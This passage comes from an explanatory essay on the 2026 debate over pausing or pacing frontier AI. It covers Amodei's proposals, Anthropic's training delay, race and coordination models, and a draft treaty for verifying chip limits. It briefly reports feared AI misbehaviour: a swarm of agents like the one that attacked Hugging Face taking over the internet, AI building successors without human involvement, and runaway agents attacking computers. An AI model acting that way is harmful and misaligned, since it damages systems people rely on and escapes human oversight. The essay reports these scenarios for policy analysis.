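Supporters of a pause answer that governments already control nuclear material and chemical and biological weapons, and that this has not turned the world into a dictatorship. They think large data centers are no harder to control. This is a good answer while training a dangerous model takes a large data center, because inspectors would have a limited number of buildings to watch. It is much less convincing later in a long ban. If training moves to home computers, as PauseAI thinks it might, enforcing the ban would mean watching private homes. The danger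 to liberty grows with the length of the ban, which is a reason to use the time well and to decide in advance how the ban would end.

Continuing to build AGI could concentrate power too. Bengio warned that whoever fully controlled an AGI could dominate everyone else, which is more power than any surveillance law gives a government. A badly designed pause might still help the companies that are already ahead. When Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the world should have the option of a temporary pause, the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) pointed out that this would be convenient for Anthropic, whose billions in revenue would keep coming in while its competitors stood still.

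### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei argues for the most influential middle course between stopping and carrying on as before, which he calls pacing. It means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting training or technical progress.

In his September essay he gave two reasons for urgency. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, with greater abilities and the same bad behaviour, could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. He proposed three steps:

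- Every leading company would give outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

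The endorsements came within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that Musk, who now runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. The idea was easy to support because none of them had to name a speed. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said he would otherwise regard the proposal as an attempt at regulatory capture.

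At the end of November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. All three are reasons to think a stop undesirable, but none shows that it is infeasible. The first applies only to a stop that excludes authoritarian states, and a pause would only delay the benefits. His case therefore depends mainly on the belief that careful developers can make the risks "very small".

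That belief is also why Amodei thinks it useful to have a careful company at the front of the field. In his "Race to the Top" strategy, Anthropic adopts a safety practice, recruits and customers come to prefer it, and competitors copy it to keep up. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he sees little benefit in a race to match them.

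The November essay also outlined a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit their models to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones, to prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement. The government would also block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. If safety research stalled, this rule would have the same effect as the conditional pause that Amodei rejects.

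### What a six-week delay achieves

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. More than 100 technical employees moved from advancing the models to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Anthropic would also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model in research on improving AI capabilities, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

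Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project instead estimated how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland says its model gives a median of only 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. If the company kept to its 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, he would expect the full automation of AI research to arrive about two weeks later, or about two months later with a wait of 60 to 90 days. These forecasts are uncertain, but they suggest that what a company does with its newest models matters more than when it starts training the next one.

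Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was offering to slow down to 50, but revised this to 85 after reading about the 14 days. He wants the driver to stop. The comparison is fair if there will be no warning before the edge. Amodei would reply that developers learn where the edge is by moving forward slowly and looking, and the two men disagree mainly about whether developers would see it in time.

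Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects instead that a company with a stake in the outcome should not set the pace at all. He grants that Amodei's concern is probably sincere, but notes that it was not strong enough to delay Anthropic's plans to go public, and that all the proposals benefit Anthropic. He expects embedded evaluators to fail unless the government backs them. They would work beside people who earn several times as much for similar skills, and many would eventually apply for jobs at the company they were supposed to check.

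Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. On the day of the September essay, Anthropic's head of public policy called for a national law with the power to block unsafe models, according to Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026). The November essay proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. But Karpf is right about incentives. Anthropic chose the length of its own delay and will decide when it has done enough. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Share prices move for many reasons, but investors do not seem to have expected the delay to cost the company much.

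### Resilience instead of a halt

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think that the AI industry and its critics both pay too much attention to the models. Many AI executives believe that superintelligence will remove every obstacle to changing society, and some of the industry's fiercest critics seem to agree, because they treat slowing AI as the main way to stay safe. The three researchers expect people and organisations to change much more slowly than the technology, and highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want society to become better at withstanding harm, and call this resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI.

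They say slowing down "can buy valuable time", but they object to making the preservation of the status quo a goal in itself. In one of their examples, if clinical trials are what delays new treatments, as some sceptics of rapid cures argue, the next step should be to find ways to make trials faster. Where slow trials are the real constraint, a year without stronger AI would lead to fewer deaths than Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day suggests, and faster trials would save lives with or without a pause.

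Resilience works better against some dangers than others. Well-defended computer networks would limit the damage from the kind of swarm Amodei fears, but they would be little help against a superintelligence that could outwit everyone defending them. Kapoor and colleagues think AI is much better at tasks with checkable answers than at open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. If AI stays weak at open-ended tasks, institutions may have time to strengthen their defences while development continues. But institutions would probably need a slowdown to do so if Amodei is right that a dangerous swarm could be 6 to 12 months away.

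## Could rivals agree to stop, and check that they had?

Whether rivals could agree to a stop binding them all depends on what each expects to gain by continuing and whether each could tell if another had cheated.

### A worked example

Suppose two rivals can each stop or build. The numbers here are illustrative. If both stop, each gets 70. If either builds, there is a chance *p* of a catastrophe that leaves both with 0. If they avoid catastrophe, a sole builder gets 100 and the other gets 20, while two builders get 60 each. The table gives one player's average result at two levels of risk.

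| Risk and choice | Rival stops | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.1, stop | 70 | 18 |
| *p* = 0.1, build | 90 | 54 |
| *p* = 0.5, stop | 70 | 10 |
| *p* = 0.5, build | 50 | 30 |

At *p* = 0.1, a player does better by building, whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both build and get 54 each, although each could have had 70 if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to stop does not solve it, because a player gains 20 by breaking the promise. A penalty could solve it, but if inspectors had an even chance of catching a cheat, the penalty would have to exceed 40.

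Above *p* = 0.3, a player that expects its rival to stop does best by stopping too. At *p* = 0.5, it gets 70 by stopping and 50 by building. But if it expects the rival to build, it still does better by building, which gets it 30 instead of 10. Both players now want a joint stop and lack only the assurance that the other will stop. At *p* = 0.5, a player should stop if it thinks the rival is more than 50 percent likely to stop. At *p* = 0.4, that threshold rises to about 71 percent.

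Greater perceived risk can therefore make up for less trust in verification, and vice versa, but both players have to think the risk is high. If one player puts *p* at 0.1, it will build regardless, and a rival that puts *p* at 0.5 and knows this should build too.

The example assumes that a second builder adds no danger. If each project carried its own separate risk, a player who put that risk above two-thirds should stop even if the rival builds. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky would then have no reason to join the race.

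### How a race erodes safety

Developers also choose how carefully to build. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which every team builds and can gain speed by giving up safety. Each team has a random level of capability and picks a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, the chance of disaster is

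1 − μ/(*en*)

Here *n* is the number of teams, and μ measures how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. The enmity *e* runs from 0, where a team does not mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is at least *en*, the chance of disaster is zero. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams cause a disaster half the time and five teams 80 percent of the time. Halving the enmity between the two teams reduces their chance to zero.

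Openness about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. In the model, if the two hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. This result may not apply to inspections, since an inspector could confirm that a company had stopped training without revealing how good its unreleased models were.

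The teams in this model cannot bargain. In an unpublished paper, *AI races*, Ord argues that a race to very low safety is unlikely because everyone involved has better options, such as a lottery to decide who drops out. Someone would still have to make the loser drop out.

### The pressure on the companies

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Leo Gao of OpenAI added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

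The signatories sound like players in the second version of the example, who would stop if they could be sure the others would too. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. That has some value, since each company can now see that senior people at its rivals share the worry. But signing is easy, and none of these companies stopped.

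ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from September, lists the main obstacles to a coordinated slowdown as competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and Trump's opposition. Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for share offerings that might break records, although OpenAI had decided not to go public in 2026. The White House did not want the United States to lose its lead over China. Companies that agree to slow down may also violate competition law, though Altman said OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

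A government could remove much of this pressure within its own borders by giving every company the same order. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could do this with essentially no preparation, though preparing would make the order more effective and less costly. Nobody can give such an order to both the United States and China, so each would want to check on the other.

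### Chips as the handle

Inspectors can look for the hardware used to train AI, even though satellites cannot detect ideas or software. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the advanced processors inside them, so inspectors could track new chips from a small number of factories.

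*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a detailed plan for doing this, drafted by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries, and each of the two would have a veto over its decisions.

Verification would begin with every country gathering its larger groups of AI chips into registered facilities within 120 days and reporting their location, type and number, with serial numbers where possible. It would update this register at least every 90 days. Inspectors would then count the chips, watch new ones leave the factory, and approve each transfer after at least 14 days' notice. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors had certified its destruction. Countries could also demand inspections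 of sites they found suspicious.

The last step, monitoring what the chips do, is harder. A data center that runs an existing model for customers may use the same chips as one that trains a new model. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to tell the two apart. Tamper-resistant controls built into the chips might later let them do some of this remotely, but Scher and colleagues thought reliable versions were two to five years away.

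Their training limits cap the number of arithmetic operations, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The H100 in the table is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Over 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Over 10^23 operations | Banned |
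| Smaller training runs | Over 10^22 operations | Advance report, with approval from both US and Chinese inspectors |
| Keeping AI chips together or networked | Over 16 H100s or the equivalent | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

The main limit is a tenth of the one PauseAI proposed in 2024, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave room for error. They would allow exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

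### Where the checks would fail

The largest data centers are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100 chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Under their assumptions about chip speed, 1,000 H100s would reach the banned level of training in about 12 days, and 100 would take about four months. A country could therefore break the central rule at a site its rivals might never find.

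This would not immediately produce a superintelligence. A run 100 times larger would take those 1,000 hidden chips more than three years, during which an employee might talk or a buyer might leave a trail. A secret project could also spread its chips over many small sites. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they work together, wherever they are, but inspectors would first have to discover that they were working together.

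Improvements in training methods are a more serious threat to a fixed limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 a little over four years from now, and 16 H100s could train it in about a week without breaking any rule on chips. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computation on its own.

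The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. They admit they dislike this part of their plan. Two researchers sharing an idea are much harder to catch than a government running a large data center, and a free society should be reluctant to police what researchers tell each other.

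They wrote in November 2025 that the plan would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it then. They also warned that once AI could do much of AI research, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. If Amodei is right that AI is already speeding up AI research, the draft's chip limits are no longer enough on their own.

Partial agreements might be easier to check. The blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centers they build. Inspectors could enforce this without seeing anyone's code, but developers could still do any research they liked in existing data centers. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes could monitor that research. He calls them the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors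 that regulators place in banks. But bank supervisors have government authority, and China would have little reason to trust evaluators chosen by an American company.

The forum post *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* predicts that leaders will improvise in an emergency with whatever verification methods exist, rather than spend years building an inspection agency. This seems quite likely, which is a reason to test the methods now. In August 2026, IFP, an American think tank, recommended that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes work together on the technical side.

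### Two precedents

Nuclear arms control shows that hostile governments can accept intrusive checks. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could visit designated sites for 13 years, watch factory gates around the clock and sometimes x-ray vehicles as they left. The 1991 START treaty capped each side at 6,000 deployed warheads. Its parties told each other where their strategic weapons were, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. An AI agreement could copy the numerical limits, the registers of sites and the use of inspectors at factory gates.

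Negotiators also learned to limit a ban to what they could check. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. Checks also have to last as long as the ban does. The United States withdrew from the missile treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of having developed a banned missile after inspections ended.

Some differences between AI and nuclear weapons make an AI agreement harder. Inspectors can recognise a missile from the outside, but they cannot tell what a chip is computing by looking at it. The computing power needed for a given AI capability also falls threefold each year, while the uranium needed for a bomb does not. The two superpowers kept enough weapons to deter each other, so a few hidden missiles would not have decided a war. A hidden AI project, however, might gain a decisive lead if its models could improve themselves. The Treaty on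 the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and built a bomb. The world has survived those failures, but Scher and colleagues think it could not survive even one misaligned superintelligence.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of a ban without inspections. It came into force in 1975 and prohibits states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the treaty and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only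 after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States objected that the proposed system would miss cheats while exposing trade secrets and defensive research.

Joy's model was Nixon's 1969 decision to give up these weapons. It was a good decision, but the Soviet programme shows that one country's restraint does not guarantee another's. The treaty did help make such weapons disreputable, and the Soviet government had to hide its work on them. The defection also supports the draft AI agreement's emphasis on whistleblowers.

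Large-scale AI training is like nuclear weapons production because both need scarce equipment and large sites. Research into better training methods is more like biology, where a small laboratory can do both harmless and forbidden work. As training gets cheaper, AI development will become more like biology, and an agreement modelled on nuclear treaties will work less well.

### What governments have agreed to

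According to ABC News, Amodei has ranked possible agreements between the United States and its adversaries by difficulty. He thinks the most feasible is a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A "speed limit" on AI systems that build better versions of themselves would be harder still.

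He argues that a country gives up little strategic advantage by going "only somewhat fast" instead of extremely fast. In the example, a player that slows down while its rival cheats would then get more than 20, so it would need less assurance before agreeing. But a speed limit may be harder to check than a stop, because it is easier for an inspector to see that a company has shut down its training runs than to measure how fast its research is going.

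The Trump administration has preferred voluntary promises, though Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw a more cautious approach in two directives from June. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI). Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight.

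The accord creates no new legal requirements. For now, the companies have promised to check how they build AI, but not to build it more slowly. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Outside auditors could become useful for verification later.

Trump has been clearer about international rules. At the United Nations that month, he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, while 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). Days later, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold further talks in November. *China and the US agree* (ABC News, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs, and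 *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

A hotline could help if, for example, runaway AI agents from one country attacked computers in the other, whose government then had to decide whether the attack was deliberate. It requires very little trust, which is probably why the two sides could agree on it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, had urged them to go further and start discussing how to pace the development of the most advanced AI, though it conceded that their lack of trust might make this seem "a fool's errand".

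When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global AI regulation and Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xi wanted the two countries to address security risks and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

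Xi's position sounds more favourable to an agreement than Trump's, but a call for cooperation doesn't commit China to allowing inspections of its data centers. Some Chinese academics also doubt American motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for its share offering only days before it raised the idea of a pause.

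Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the United States and China had also not settled their disputes over AI chips and export controls. A country that cannot buy chips openly has a reason to hide the ones it gets, which would make an accurate register harder to compile. Under the draft agreement, members could normally sell chips to one another once inspectors were tracking them. This would give China a strong reason to join, but the United States would have to give up one of its main advantages over China.
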